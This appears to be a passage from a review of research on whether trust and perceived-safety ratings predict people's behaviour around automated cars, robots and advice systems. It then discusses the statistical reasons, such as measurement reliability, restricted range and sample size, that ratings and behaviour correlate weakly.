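The more closely the questions concerned this piece of advice, the better they predicted whether people followed it. Someone sceptical of technology may still find a suggestion to see a doctor sensible. The low correlation for general propensity to trust resembles the result for trait trust among the aviators.

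The advantage of the new questionnaire over the Jian scale is less certain. The two scales correlate at 0.67, and if the same is true among these 146 people, a standard test of the difference between the correlations of 0.35 and 0.24 gives a p-value of about 0.09. Asking about trust after the second choice may also have favoured the new questionnaire, because people who had just followed the advice were likely to say they felt positive about relying on it. Asking before that choice would avoid this problem.

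Even taken at face value, a correlation of 0.35 leaves about 88% of the variation in reliance unexplained. Kopka and colleagues recommend measuring actual behaviour alongside trust whenever possible. They acknowledge that their measure was narrow, since people can follow advice only partly or check it elsewhere before deciding.

### Overruling a car

Some behaviour that looks like distrust is part of using the system properly. In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation* (Stapel, Gentner and Happee, 2022), 30 people drove a Toyota Corolla on public roads near Delft and Rotterdam, with and without driver support. The system kept a set distance from the car ahead and gently steered towards the centre of the lane. Drivers reported 65.4% trust in the automation on average, but they overrode the lane centring 3.1 times per minute. While the car controlled its speed, they kept a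 foot on or above the pedals 65.8% of the time.

Stapel and colleagues counted a conflict whenever the driver's steering differed from the system's. This count makes the drivers appear to trust the car much less than they said, but it is a poor measure of whether they would have wanted to leave the steering to the car, because they had no option of doing so. Toyota's steering support cannot keep the car in its lane without continuous help from the driver. If it detects no steering from the driver, the car starts to swerve and the system eventually switches off. Even a driver with complete trust would therefore have caused some conflicts.

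Drivers who reported more trust did not have significantly fewer steering conflicts. If distrust led to conflicts, the correlation would be negative, but it was 0.22. This comes from only about 25 drivers. Foot position was slightly more informative. Drivers with high trust tended to keep their feet away from the pedals for longer, but changes in a driver's trust during the journey were not correlated with changes in foot position (r = −0.02). Drivers also moved their feet away more on the busier road than on the quiet one, although their trust was no higher there. The busier road always came later in the journey, so they may have wanted to stretch their legs.

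The study also offers some indirect evidence about self-confidence. Every 40 seconds, an experimenter in the back seat asked drivers how much they trusted the automation and how much they trusted the situation as a whole. With the automation on, drivers rated their trust in the situation at 84% and in the automation at 75%. Stapel and colleagues attribute the difference to drivers' confidence in themselves. This is plausible because the drivers still had their hands on the wheel, but the study did not measure self-confidence during the drive.

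### Following a faulty robot

In two earlier robot experiments, people did the reverse and followed a machine they had good reason to doubt. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem and colleagues, 2015), 40 people visited a house where a companion robot behaved either correctly or erratically. The robot then made strange requests, such as asking the visitor to throw away someone else's unopened letters or pour orange juice into a pot plant. Visitors who met the erratic robot rated it less reliable and less trustworthy, but this made little difference to whether they did what it asked. The request itself mattered more, including whether its effects could be undone.

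In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) staged the kind of emergency that Chita-Tegmark and colleagues later asked people to imagine. A robot guided each of 26 participants to a room, and it performed badly for half of them. Minutes later, artificial smoke filled the corridor and an alarm sounded. All 26, including those who had just seen the robot perform badly, followed it instead of leaving the way they had come in.

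Overtrust may explain why every participant followed the robot, but they may instead have trusted the university not to put a dangerous robot in charge, or had too little time to think of an alternative. Because they all followed it, there was no difference in behaviour for a trust questionnaire to predict.

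## Feeling safe and acting cautiously near vehicles and robots

Someone who keeps well away from a delivery robot may feel perfectly safe because of that distance. Perceived safety is therefore harder to compare with behaviour than trust is. A driver who trusts a car more should check on it less, so researchers can predict the direction of the relation. The direction is harder to predict for perceived safety, because people act partly to feel safe and their actions quickly change the feeling that researchers ask them to rate.

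Suppose that a pedestrian's felt safety near a robot, out of 10, depends only on their confidence in the robot and their distance from it in metres:

felt safety = confidence + distance

Three pedestrians each step back until their felt safety reaches 8.

| Pedestrian | Confidence in the robot | Distance they choose | Felt safety at that distance | Felt safety at 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 m | 8 | 5 |
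| B | 4 | 4 m | 8 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 2 m | 8 | 9 |

When the pedestrians choose their own distance, they all give the same rating, so researchers can tell who has confidence in the robot only from the distances. If a corridor keeps everyone 3 metres away, researchers have to use the ratings instead. Caution and comfort can also rise together. For example, a fourth pedestrian who is as confident as B but wants a felt safety of 10 will stand 6 metres away and be both more cautious and more comfortable than B.

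Real people are unlikely to regulate their feelings so exactly. Hulse (2022), in *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, describes a similar theory by the psychologist Wilde, that people adjust their behaviour to keep perceived risk near a level they prefer. Hulse notes that researchers dispute this theory, but it is hard to deny that people adjust their behaviour somewhat when they feel at risk. Hulse also describes an English street shared by cars and pedestrians, where pedestrians took detours around the edge and 80% of those interviewed said they felt safer when the space was not shared. A researcher who only counted close encounters with cars could have missed their unease, because the detours prevented some of those encounters.

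### Trust and distance at a virtual crossing

Some pedestrian studies have found that ratings and behaviour agree. In *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles* (Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues, 2019), 30 people, nearly all students, walked on a treadmill to carry balls one at a time across a two-lane street in virtual reality. The task disguised the researchers' interest in how they crossed. The automated cars drove defensively, normally or aggressively, with or without a traffic light, and participants rated their trust after each of the six combinations.

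Participants trusted the cars more when the cars seemed less aggressive and when there was a traffic light. With higher trust, they stepped out closer to the cars and spent longer jaywalking. When the cars drove normally or aggressively, participants with higher trust also looked less at approaching cars while crossing. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, participants waited longer when trust was higher, and their walking speed was unrelated to trust. Jayaraman and colleagues suggest that trusting pedestrians were in less of a hurry.

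The traffic light may be a simpler explanation. Participants could press a button and wait for the cars' light to turn red, which takes time. Cars stopped at a light are close to the people crossing in front of them. The light could therefore have raised trust, lengthened the wait and shortened the distance, without trust affecting either behaviour.

The analysis cannot rule this out. The researchers predicted behaviour from the average trust rating in each condition, so the results show that people crossed closer to the cars in conditions with higher trust, not whether more trusting people did so. The gaze results come from separate analyses of each driving style, with two observations per person, one with the light and one without. People have less reason to watch the cars when a light is stopping them from crossing.

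In a 2021 virtual-reality experiment by Bindschädel and colleagues with 51 people, crossing behaviour also predicted how safe participants said they felt. Here too, the vehicle could be responsible for both, because a car that brakes early gives people reason to cross sooner and feel safer.

### Distracted drivers and short gaps

Ratings and behaviour diverged more clearly in an experiment that varied the driver. Nuñez Velasco, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Will pedestrians cross the road before an automated vehicle?*, placed 20 people at the edge of a virtual one-way street. Two cars approached at 30 km/h, 3.5 or 5.5 seconds apart, and participants could cross between them if they felt safe. The second car stopped for them in half of the trials. Its driver looked at the road or at a phone, or there was no driver. Most participants completed 108 trials, then rated each of the three situations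 from pictures.

| | Attentive driver | Distracted driver | No driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated safety of crossing (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Rated ability to cross (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Odds of crossing if the car did not stop, relative to an attentive driver | 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Start of crossing if the car did not stop, relative to an attentive driver | – | 0.03 s earlier | 0.03 s earlier |

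Participants thought it much safer to cross in front of an attentive driver than a distracted one, but their behaviour hardly differed. None of the differences in the two lower rows is statistically significant, and the odds of crossing were, if anything, higher with a distracted driver. The gap between the cars mattered far more, with the odds of crossing 92% lower for the shorter gap. Participants' risk ratings did not predict whether they crossed, and a one-point difference in rating was associated with a difference of only 0.02 seconds in when they started.

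Participants may not have seen the driver in time. In a separate test, they could make out a driver from about 34 metres on average. With the longer gap, the second car was still about 46 metres away when the road cleared, so many could start crossing before they knew whether anyone was driving. Visibility doesn't fully explain the result, because the driver also made little difference with the shorter gap, when the car was only about 29 metres away. But the driver was much more prominent in the pictures than on the road, so the ratings may show how risky each situation looks to someone thinking about the driver, not how safe participants felt as they stepped out.

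### What a late start means

Nuñez Velasco and colleagues measured crossing initiation time from the moment the first car had passed. Whether a late start is cautious depends on what the approaching car does. If the car is stopping, a pedestrian who waits until it has stopped is being careful. If it isn't stopping, a delay leaves the pedestrian less time to cross. A pedestrian who needs 3.5 seconds to cross in a 5.5-second gap has 2 seconds to spare after starting immediately, but only 1.5 after hesitating for half a second.

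In the experiment, when the gap was short and the car yielded, most participants waited for it to stop completely, so they started on average about 3 seconds later than with the longer gap. When the car did not yield, they started slightly earlier if the gap was short, because they had little time. Averaging all the start times would therefore mix careful waiting with hesitation.

The effect of the distracted driver also depended on whether the car yielded. With a distracted driver, participants started about 0.07 seconds later than with an attentive one when the car yielded, but about 0.03 seconds earlier when it did not. This probably explains why the paper's abstract reports a shorter initiation time with a distracted driver, while its discussion reports a longer one. Both differences are too small to matter much to a pedestrian.

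Twelve of the 20 participants believed that the cars were automated. They started 0.24 seconds later than the others, which looks like caution, but they also walked more slowly, which Nuñez Velasco and colleagues treat as a possible sign of feeling safe. As a result, they reached the other side with 0.58 seconds less to spare when the car did not yield. Their trust ratings were no higher than those of the other eight. With such small groups, the difference could come from ordinary factors such as walking speed, but these results show that two behavioural measures can disagree with each other as much as with a questionnaire. Measuring the time to spare helps because it reflects the combined danger of starting late and walking slowly.

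### Displays that make people feel safer

External displays are meant to make people feel safer and help them decide sooner. In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) tested both effects with 40 people, who each played a pedestrian, a driver and a cyclist in virtual reality. An automated car always gave way, and in half of the trials a band of cyan light around the car pulsed to show this.

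The display raised perceived safety from 0.64 to 1.62 on a scale from −3 to +3, and trust from 2.97 to 3.72 out of 5. The improvement did not differ significantly between drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, but the effect on timing did. With the display, drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds sooner and cyclists 1.4 seconds later, while the time at which pedestrians stepped into the road did not change significantly. A researcher with only the ratings would conclude that the display helps everyone equally, and one with only the timing might conclude that it helps drivers and confuses cyclists.

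The two results may be compatible. The light blinked after the car had stopped, and some participants complained that this was too late. A late signal can reassure pedestrians without speeding up their decision. Cyclists looked at the automated cars more in some of the conditions with the display, so they may have been waiting for the signal. Starting later may even have been safer.

The ratings may also exaggerate the benefit. Before each trial, participants read whether the vehicles would use a display and what its blinking meant, so the hypothesis was easy to guess. The car always gave way, so the experiment could not show whether the display would make people feel safe when they were not.

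Gaze was almost unrelated to the ratings. How soon participants looked at the automated car correlated at −0.04 with perceived safety, and average fixation length correlated at 0.004 with trust. The only significant correlation was between total time looking at the car and mental demand, at −0.11. These figures combine all roles and traffic conditions, so relations in opposite directions could have cancelled out. For example, a cyclist may look at the car for longer out of worry, while a pedestrian may do so because the light is reassuring.

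### Two lanes with conflicting signals

A display can also make crossing feel easier while reducing the safety margin. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), 45 people aged 20 to 28 crossed two lanes of slow automated cars in virtual reality. The cars had no display, one showing what the car was doing ("Braking" or "Driving"), or one showing an instruction to the pedestrian ("Walk" or "Stop"). The displays and the cars' behaviour could differ between lanes.

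Participants rated their workload after each of 18 trials. The table compares these ratings with the average wait and with the time between the pedestrian leaving the near lane and the next car reaching the same spot. The workload figures come from the researchers' statistical model.

| Cars with a display | Rated workload, compared with no display | Wait before crossing | Time to spare in the near lane |
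|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.7 s | 2.6 s |
| Near lane, about the vehicle | 30% lower | 8.9 s | 1.7 s |
| Near lane, instructions | 36% lower | 7.6 s | 1.8 s |
| Far lane, about the vehicle | 24% lower | 9.5 s | 2.0 s |
| Far lane, instructions | 17% lower | 9.1 s | 2.0 s |
| Both lanes | 10% to 16% higher | 13.4 to 15.0 s | 1.2 to 1.9 s |

Ratings and behaviour agree well here. People found crossing easier and waited less with displays in one lane, and found it harder and waited longer with displays in both. The time they spent looking at cars in the near lane followed the same pattern. But neither workload nor waiting time shows how much time people had to spare. They had less with every combination of displays than with none, even when they waited longest.

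The instructions caused the most trouble when only the cars in one lane displayed them. In some trials, cars in the far lane gave way and displayed an instruction to walk, while cars in the near lane kept coming without any display. Ye and colleagues classed 24 of the 45 participants as misled in this situation, compared with 5 when the far cars had the other display. Yet participants rated the instructions as more useful and more satisfying. The researchers classed participants as misled if both their wait and their time looking at the near lane fell below thresholds taken from trials without the misleading signal. They did not ask participants whether they had misunderstood, so some of these people may just have judged the traffic quickly.

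Trust and risk ratings were less informative than workload ratings. Neither trust in automated vehicles nor their perceived risk predicted how long people waited or looked at the near lane. People with more trust had serious conflicts there more often, meaning less than 1.5 seconds to spare, but perceived risk was unrelated to these conflicts. One likely reason is that participants rated trust and risk only once, at the end and in general terms, so these ratings could not capture changes between trials as the workload ratings could.

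### Driverless pods in London

Virtual traffic cannot injure anyone, so people may behave differently around real vehicles. Hulse surveyed 267 people who lived or worked in Greenwich, London, before a trial of driverless shuttle pods there. Respondents thought pedestrians would face about the same risk around automated vehicles as around ordinary ones. During the trial, researchers discreetly watched people meet the pods, which travelled at about 9 miles per hour in a space shared with pedestrians and cyclists.

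Of 66 pedestrians who arrived at a crossing point as a pod approached, 48% crossed in front of it, 41% crossed behind it and only 11% waited for it to pass. In earlier studies of ordinary vehicles, 60% to 65% of pedestrians did not wait, so people seemed bolder around the pods than the survey suggests. But they seemed more cautious when a pod approached along their own path. Among 264 such encounters, 95% of people who met a pod head-on moved aside, as did 73% of those approached from behind. When no pods were present, most people walked in the middle of the space or spread across it.

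Hulse concludes that people were not taking undue risks and were probably somewhat uncertain and uncomfortable around the pods. This is reasonable for the passing encounters, but the crossings are harder to interpret. People may have stepped out because the pods were slow, not because they were driverless. An ordinary vehicle at the same speed and place would have been a better comparison than older studies of other roads. The survey also asked about the risk of becoming a casualty in traffic, which is different from how safe someone feels near a slow pod.

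Different people took part in the survey and the observations, so the study cannot show whether people who perceived more risk behaved more cautiously. It does allow a rough comparison between men and women. Women rated the risk higher, and consistent with this, a smaller share of them crossed in front of a pod (about 7 of 21 women, compared with 25 of 45 men). However, this difference in crossing was not statistically significant.

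People's accounts of their own caution can also be wrong. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a hidden driver controlled a seemingly driverless car. Pedestrians crossed in front of it the same way they crossed in front of a car with a visible driver, but most said they had acted differently from normal. They may have remembered their unease and assumed it had changed their behaviour, or they may have changed something the researchers did not measure, such as how long they stared at the empty seat.

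Feeling less safe does not always make people wait for a larger gap. *Wait or cross?* (Ye, Che and colleagues, 2026) cites a virtual-reality experiment by Woodman and colleagues in which 28 people met a line of four automated vehicles. In a shared space, participants reported feeling less safe than on a road with a pavement, but they were more likely to accept a small gap. They may have felt no safer waiting than crossing when there was no pavement to wait on.

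### Holding a button while it feels safe

Some researchers ask pedestrians to press a button instead of crossing. In a 2019 experiment by de Clercq and colleagues, 28 people stood at the edge of a virtual road and pressed a handheld button when they felt safe to cross. If participants hold the button down for as long as they feel safe, researchers get a continuous record that can be matched to the position of each vehicle.

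Suppose a car approaches and stops over 10 seconds. A pedestrian holds the button for the first 3 seconds, while the car is far away, releases it for 4 seconds as the car gets close, and presses it again for the last 3 seconds, once the car is clearly stopping. The button is down for 60% of the time. Another pedestrian who releases it after 6 seconds and never presses it again has the same total, but seems not to have believed the car would stop. Neither a rating at the end of the trial nor the percentage alone would show this difference.

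Pressing the button is a form of self-report, like marking a number on a questionnaire, even though a computer records it to the millisecond. The press relates to safety only because of the researchers' instructions. If they had told participants to press the button when they saw a blue car, the same movement would not measure anything about safety. Stepping into the road exposes a pedestrian to the car whatever the instructions are, but a pedestrian who presses the button too early is still at the kerb and faces no consequences.

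It is still a better form of self-report than a later rating for some purposes, because participants don't have to remember how they felt. But it adds errors. People take time to react, so each press and release comes slightly late, and someone absorbed in watching a car may forget to let go. People may also set different standards, as they do with rating scales, so that one might press when crossing is probably safe and another only when it is certainly safe.

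Button presses and questionnaires are both self-reports, so even when they agree, researchers still have to compare them with actual crossing. A pedestrian can feel safe to cross but stay where they are, perhaps because they are waiting for a friend, or cross without feeling safe because they are late. If participants are asked to press the button when they would start to cross, the press measures a stated intention, which is closer to behaviour, but a misjudgement still has no consequences for them.

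Ye, Che and colleagues showed 603 people virtual-reality videos of a line of automated trucks. On average, participants let about five gaps go by before choosing to cross, and they chose a gap of about 5.35 seconds. Perceived risk was the strongest influence on this choice in their model, and trust affected it partly by lowering perceived risk. Risk ratings and crossing decisions agreed much more closely here than in the experiment with the distracted driver, where people actually walked and their ratings hardly predicted what they did. The two studies also differ in their vehicles, questions and sample sizes, but part of the closer agreement may arise because the truck study compared what people said about risk with what they said they would do.

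### Perceived safety near robots

In many robot experiments, the researchers decide how close the robot comes, so participants are less able to make themselves feel safe by moving away. Their ratings can then show more about their confidence in the robot, as in the corridor example. Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi took this approach in *Do you feel safe with your robot?* (2022). Twenty-seven young adults interacted with a robot that behaved normally at first and then in ways meant to cause discomfort, reduce perceived safety, weaken the sense of control or create distrust. Participants filled in questionnaires after each condition, and the researchers also recorded video and physiological signals.

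Ratings of comfort, control, trust and perceived safety were correlated. Some of this correlation probably reflects a real connection, since a robot that ignores commands gives people reason to feel both powerless and unsafe. But people's rating habits would have produced some correlation anyway. Changing the robot's behaviour does not separate the four ratings, because a fault meant to create distrust can also make people uncomfortable.

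The researchers then tried to predict the safety ratings from the recordings. Physiological signals predicted them better than facial expressions did, which fits the finding that people who feel unsafe in an automated car may not show it on their faces. As in *TRUCE-AV*, however, the researchers treated the ratings as correct, so the comparison cannot show which signal better measures how safe people feel. Physiological signals can also reflect surprise or amusement, both of which a misbehaving robot may cause.

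*Integrating Perceptions* (Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi, 2025) presents a model of safety that starts from the robot's movements. Engineers often calculate physical safety from measurements such as the robot's distance and speed relative to a person. The model adds a personal parameter, ρ, which the researchers fit to each person's safety ratings, so the same robot movement can count as safer for one person than for another. In a simulated rescue, participants felt safer when the robot behaved predictably. Those who played casualties felt less safe with repeated exposure to the robot, perhaps partly because they could not step back from it.

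The personal parameter helps account for differences in how two people rate the same movement, but it cannot identify the cause. Someone who is afraid of robots and someone who never gives high ratings could end up with the same value. Measuring how far each person backs away when free to move would help tell them apart, since only the frightened person has a reason to keep a greater distance.

The distinction between perceived and actual safety matters most if a robot uses such a model to decide how close to come. It might approach a fearless person more closely than a nervous one, even though a collision would hurt both equally. Engineers therefore need to use the chance of injury to set limits on speed and distance, and use people's ratings only to make the robot more careful than those limits require.

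## Why the two kinds of measure diverge

What people say about trust and safety often reveals little about what they will do. It is tempting to conclude that one of the two measures must be wrong. The argument usually goes as follows:

1. Trust questionnaires and behavioural measures both measure trust.
2. Valid measures of the same thing correlate with each other.
3. Trust questionnaires and behavioural measures hardly correlate.
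4. So at least one of them is not a valid measure of trust.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is doubtful. Even if all the premises were true, the argument would not show which measure to discard.

### An attitude is not an act

If trust is an attitude, as Lee and See define it, only the questionnaire measures trust itself. Behaviour also has other causes, such as self-confidence and workload, so the correlation between the two measures can be weak even if both are accurate. For example, someone who truthfully says they love swimming may not have swum for a month because the pool is closed.

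Ajzen and Fishbein, whose sequence from beliefs to behaviour Lee and See borrowed, proposed the compatibility principle (also called the correspondence principle) in 1977. According to this principle, an attitude predicts behaviour better the more closely the measures of attitude and behaviour match in target, action, context and time. A general attitude therefore predicts one specific act poorly. *Why Self-Report Measures of Self-Control and Inhibition Tasks Do Not Substantially Correlate* (Wennerhold and Friese, 2020) applies the principle to research on self-control.

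| Element | Questionnaire item: "I trust the system" | Behaviour that researchers record |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The whole system | The car's steering |
| Action | Not specified | Taking both hands off the wheel |
| Context | Not specified | A motorway in heavy rain |
| Time | Not specified | The next five minutes |

A driver who trusts the system in general may well keep hold of the wheel in heavy rain. A question that matches this behaviour more closely would be "How much would you trust the car to steer if you took your hands off the wheel for the next five minutes in this rain?"

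Kopka and colleagues' results fit the principle, since trust in a particular piece of health advice was a better predictor of whether people followed it than their general propensity to trust technology. A drawback of compatibility is that the more exactly a question describes an act, the more people have to forecast their own behaviour to answer it, and an accurate forecast doesn't show that trust caused the act.

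Researchers can also improve the match by recording many acts instead of one. Suppose trust correlates at 0.15 with each of ten decisions to use the automation, and these decisions correlate at 0.20 with one another. Trust then correlates at about 0.28 with the number of times a person uses it, because the peculiarities of each occasion partly cancel out.

### Different ways of producing a response

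Psychologists have found the same weak relation in other fields. Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020), in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, report average correlations between 0 and 0.20 for self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity. They argue that behavioural tasks and questionnaires call for different kinds of response. A task presents people with unusual stimuli in a tightly controlled situation, usually encourages them to do their best, and records their performance, such as speed or accuracy. A questionnaire asks people to think back over many ordinary situations and report how they normally behave and how they perceive their performance.

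The last difference matters in research on empathy, for example. Dang and colleagues cite a study of people with "dark" personality traits such as narcissism. These traits were strongly related to self-reported empathy but unrelated to performance on reliable empathy tasks, which suggests that such people can empathise but tend not to. Both measures could be accurate, although they seem to conflict.

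The evidence is most extensive for self-control. *A meta-analysis of the convergent validity of self-control measures* (Duckworth and Kern, 2011) combined 282 samples with more than 33,000 participants. Some studies used questionnaires, and others used executive-function tasks, which test how well people direct their attention and hold back automatic responses. In the Stroop task, for example, people see the word "red" in blue ink and must name the ink colour. The table shows the average correlations.

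| | Executive-function tasks | Self-report questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Executive-function tasks | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Self-report questionnaires | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Questionnaires filled in by parents, teachers or others | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The correlation of 0.10 between self-reports and tasks comes from 51 samples with 3,922 people. It is weak evidence against the questionnaires, because the tasks hardly correlate with one another either. Shared-method inflation may explain part of the agreement between self-report questionnaires, but it is less likely to explain the 0.48 correlation, because a teacher or friend doesn't share the participant's rating habits.

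Trust research only partly resembles self-control research. A study that tells drivers to take over as fast as possible measures their best performance, as the Stroop task does, but one that lets them switch the automation on and off freely measures their typical behaviour. If Dang and colleagues are right, trust ratings should predict voluntary use of a system better than they predict takeover times when drivers are told to hurry.

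### How random error weakens a correlation

Two valid measures of the same thing can correlate weakly, because validity is a matter of degree. If two measures each correlate at 0.7 with trust, the correlation between them can be anywhere from −0.02 to 1. It is 0.49 if whatever else affects one measure is unrelated to whatever else affects the other.

Random error is one of these other influences. A driver may respond late because of a sneeze, or circle 5 instead of 6 for no particular reason. Measurement reliability is the share of the variance in a score that comes from consistent differences between people, and it limits how strongly two scores can correlate:

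observed r = true r × √(measurement reliability of x × measurement reliability of y)

Suppose the true correlation between trust and reliance is 0.50, the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.90 and the behavioural measure has a reliability of 0.50. Measurement error would weaken the observed correlation, an effect called attenuation, to 0.50 × √(0.90 × 0.50), or about 0.34. Trust would account for 25% of the variation in reliance but would seem to account for only 11%.

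Researchers can use the formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. With the same two reliabilities, the weighted average correlation of 0.16 between trust and reliance in Patton's review becomes 0.16 / √0.45, or about 0.24, which is still low. The table shows how the result depends on the reliability of the behavioural measure, assuming a reliability of 0.90 for the questionnaire.

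| Reliability of the behavioural measure | Observed r if the true r is 0.50 | True r if the observed r is 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

Measurement error alone could hide a true correlation of 0.50 only if the reliability of the behavioural measure were as low as about 0.11. That is implausibly low for the share of a half-hour drive that someone spends looking at the road, but more plausible for a driver's response to a single staged emergency. Researchers cannot calculate the reliability of a response they record only once.

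The correction also assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. If drivers adjust their trust ratings to fit a late response, as some may have done on the test track, the observed correlation will be stronger instead of weaker. Researchers who use Cronbach's alpha as the questionnaire's reliability may correct too little, because alpha is based on a single occasion. If the questionnaire's reliability were 0.70 instead of 0.90, the corrected correlation in the example would rise slightly, from 0.24 to 0.27.

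### Robust effects and unreliable scores

Experiments that produce very consistent effects can be especially poor at measuring differences between people. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, gave students seven well-known attention and control tasks twice, three weeks apart. The reliability of the main scores ranged from 0 to 0.82 and averaged about 0.45. The same students' answers to an impulsivity questionnaire had reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.91. Yet the tasks produce very dependable effects. For example, every laboratory in a group that repeated the Stroop experiment found the expected slowdown.

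The paradox arises because "reliable" has two meanings. An experimental effect is reliable if nearly everyone shows it, while a score is reliable if it ranks people consistently. When people respond alike, the first kind of reliability is easier to achieve and the second is harder. Suppose a warning sound makes drivers brake 0.5 seconds sooner on average, and researchers measure each driver's benefit with a typical error of 0.15 seconds.

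| | Drivers benefit about equally | Drivers benefit to different degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the true benefit | 0.1 s | 0.3 s |
| Average benefit, in standard deviations of the observed scores | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Measurement reliability | 0.31 | 0.80 |

The evidence that the warning works is clearest when drivers benefit from it about equally. But most of the variation between their scores is then error, so the scores are nearly useless for finding out whether trusting drivers benefit more.

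Subtracting a baseline often makes the problem worse. Hedge and colleagues asked people to indicate the direction of an arrow surrounded by distracting arrows. In one of their samples, response times had a reliability of 0.74 when the arrows agreed and 0.66 when they conflicted, but the reliability of the difference was only 0.40. People who are fast in one condition tend to be fast in the other, so subtraction removes much of the real variation between them and leaves the measurement error from both conditions. The same can happen when researchers subtract each driver's glances in manual driving from their glances in automated driving, which is a sensible way to allow for looking habits. If each measure has a reliability of 0.70 and the two correlate at 0.50, the reliability of the difference is also 0.40.

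*Clarifying the reliability paradox* (2025) points out that unreliable scores shrink differences between groups as well as correlations. Researchers therefore cannot avoid the problem by comparing a high-trust group with a low-trust group. With a behavioural reliability of 0.50, a true difference of 0.50 standard deviations will appear as about 0.35.

Better task design can improve reliability. In *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* (2023), researchers redesigned some standard tasks so that people had to process the conflicting information, and got reliable individual scores from fewer than 100 trials per task. Draheim, Tsukahara and colleagues (2020) found that tasks scored on accuracy instead of speed were more reliable and correlated more strongly with one another. At least some of the weak correlations in older research therefore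 came from the tasks, not from the abilities they were supposed to measure.

### When participants are too alike

A correlation also shrinks if participants vary less than the people the researchers want to learn about, a problem called restricted range. People who distrust automated cars may be less likely to volunteer for a ride in one, and those who do volunteer may all give high ratings to a car that drives well. In the pod study, average trust ratings were above 9 out of 10. If trust and reliance correlate at 0.30 in the general public, but trust varies only half as much among volunteers, the correlation among volunteers will be about 0.16.

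Random error alone cannot plausibly explain an average correlation as low as the one in Patton's review, but random error combined with a restricted range of trust could. Suppose again that the true correlation is 0.50 and the reliabilities are 0.90 and 0.50 in the general public. If true trust varies half as much among volunteers, the observed correlation will fall to about 0.15, which is close to Patton's average.

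Researchers would need to know how widely trust varies in the public to tell whether it varies less in their sample, and a sample in which it varied half as much would be unusually uniform. Restricted range does not seem to explain why questionnaires and tasks correlate so weakly in studies of self-control. Hedge and colleagues' students varied about as much as samples from the general population. *The (In)significance of Executive Functions for the Trait of Self-Control* reports very large differences between its participants, yet Wennerhold and Friese list it among the studies that found little or no correlation between the two kinds of measure.

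Behaviour can have a restricted range too, as in the emergency evacuation experiment, where everyone followed the robot.

### What small samples can show

Small samples make correlations erratic, though not lower on average. If 35 people show a correlation of 0.30 between trust and a behavioural measure, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.58, so the true relation could be strong or absent.

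The table shows how many people a study needs for an 80% chance of finding a significant correlation, at the usual 5% threshold.

| True correlation | Participants needed |
|---|---|
| 0.63 | 17 |
| 0.50 | 29 |
| 0.30 | 84 |
| 0.20 | 194 |
| 0.16 | 304 |

A study with 17 participants, like the one with Army aviators, is therefore likely to detect only very strong correlations. These figures apply to the observable correlation, which measurement error weakens. Hedge and colleagues give the example of a true correlation of 0.30 between measures with reliabilities of 0.40 and 0.70. Error reduces the observable correlation to 0.16, so the study needs 304 participants rather than the 84 that would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.30.

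Even showing that a correlation is low takes a fairly large sample. A study that found a correlation of exactly zero would need about 97 participants for its 95% confidence interval to rule out correlations of 0.20 or more in either direction. Estimating a low correlation precisely takes more people still. *The Factorial Validity of the Norwegian Version of the Multicomponent Training Distress* cites Kretzschmar and Gignac's finding that estimates of a true correlation of 0.20 became stable at about 220 people with perfectly reliable measures, and at 490 or more with reliabilities of 0.70.

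Small studies can also exaggerate correlations. With 35 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 to be significant, so if the true value is 0.20, every significant result in the expected direction will be too high. *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* shows this with a simulation that draws samples of 10 to 150 from a population of 10,000 in which the correlation is 0.3. In the small samples, the significant correlations were much higher than 0.3. If journals prefer significant results, published correlations will tend to be too high.

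### Is error the main cause?

Wennerhold and Friese accept that many self-control tasks are unreliable, but would expect only a low correlation between questionnaires and tasks even if the tasks were reliable. Like Dang and colleagues, they point out that questionnaires ask about typical behaviour, while tasks test something closer to maximum performance. They also note that questionnaires cover many occasions and kinds of temptation, while a task covers one occasion and one narrow kind of impulse. For example, holding back the word "red" for a fraction of a second may have little to do with resisting a chocolate bar. *Do Rating and Task Measures of Control Abilities Assess the Same Thing?* also concludes that the discrepancy is not just a result of poor reliability or validity, and identifies six main differences between the two kinds of measure.

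Some researchers argue that random error is not the main reason task and questionnaire results diverge. Their best evidence comes from studies that remove this error statistically. Each participant completes several tasks, and researchers estimate a latent variable that represents what the tasks have in common. An accidental slip in one task is unrelated to slips in the others, so it does not affect the latent variable. If random error were the main problem, the latent variables for tasks and questionnaires should correlate strongly. *Executive Functions and Impulsivity as Transdiagnostic Correlates of Psychopathology in Childhood* (2022) found only a modest correlation. *Multiple dimensions of reward-sensitivity and cognitive control relate to psychopathology* (2026) likewise found only a weak correlation between the latent variables for reported and task-based control.

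This is strong evidence that error does not explain all of the divergence, but tasks that correlate at only about 0.15 have little in common for a latent variable to represent. Wennerhold and Friese note that individual tasks often correlate at only 0.3 to 0.5 with the latent variable, so it accounts for 9% to 25% of the variation in each. The latent variable may represent a narrow skill that the tasks happen to share, and may be a poor guide to what better tasks would show.

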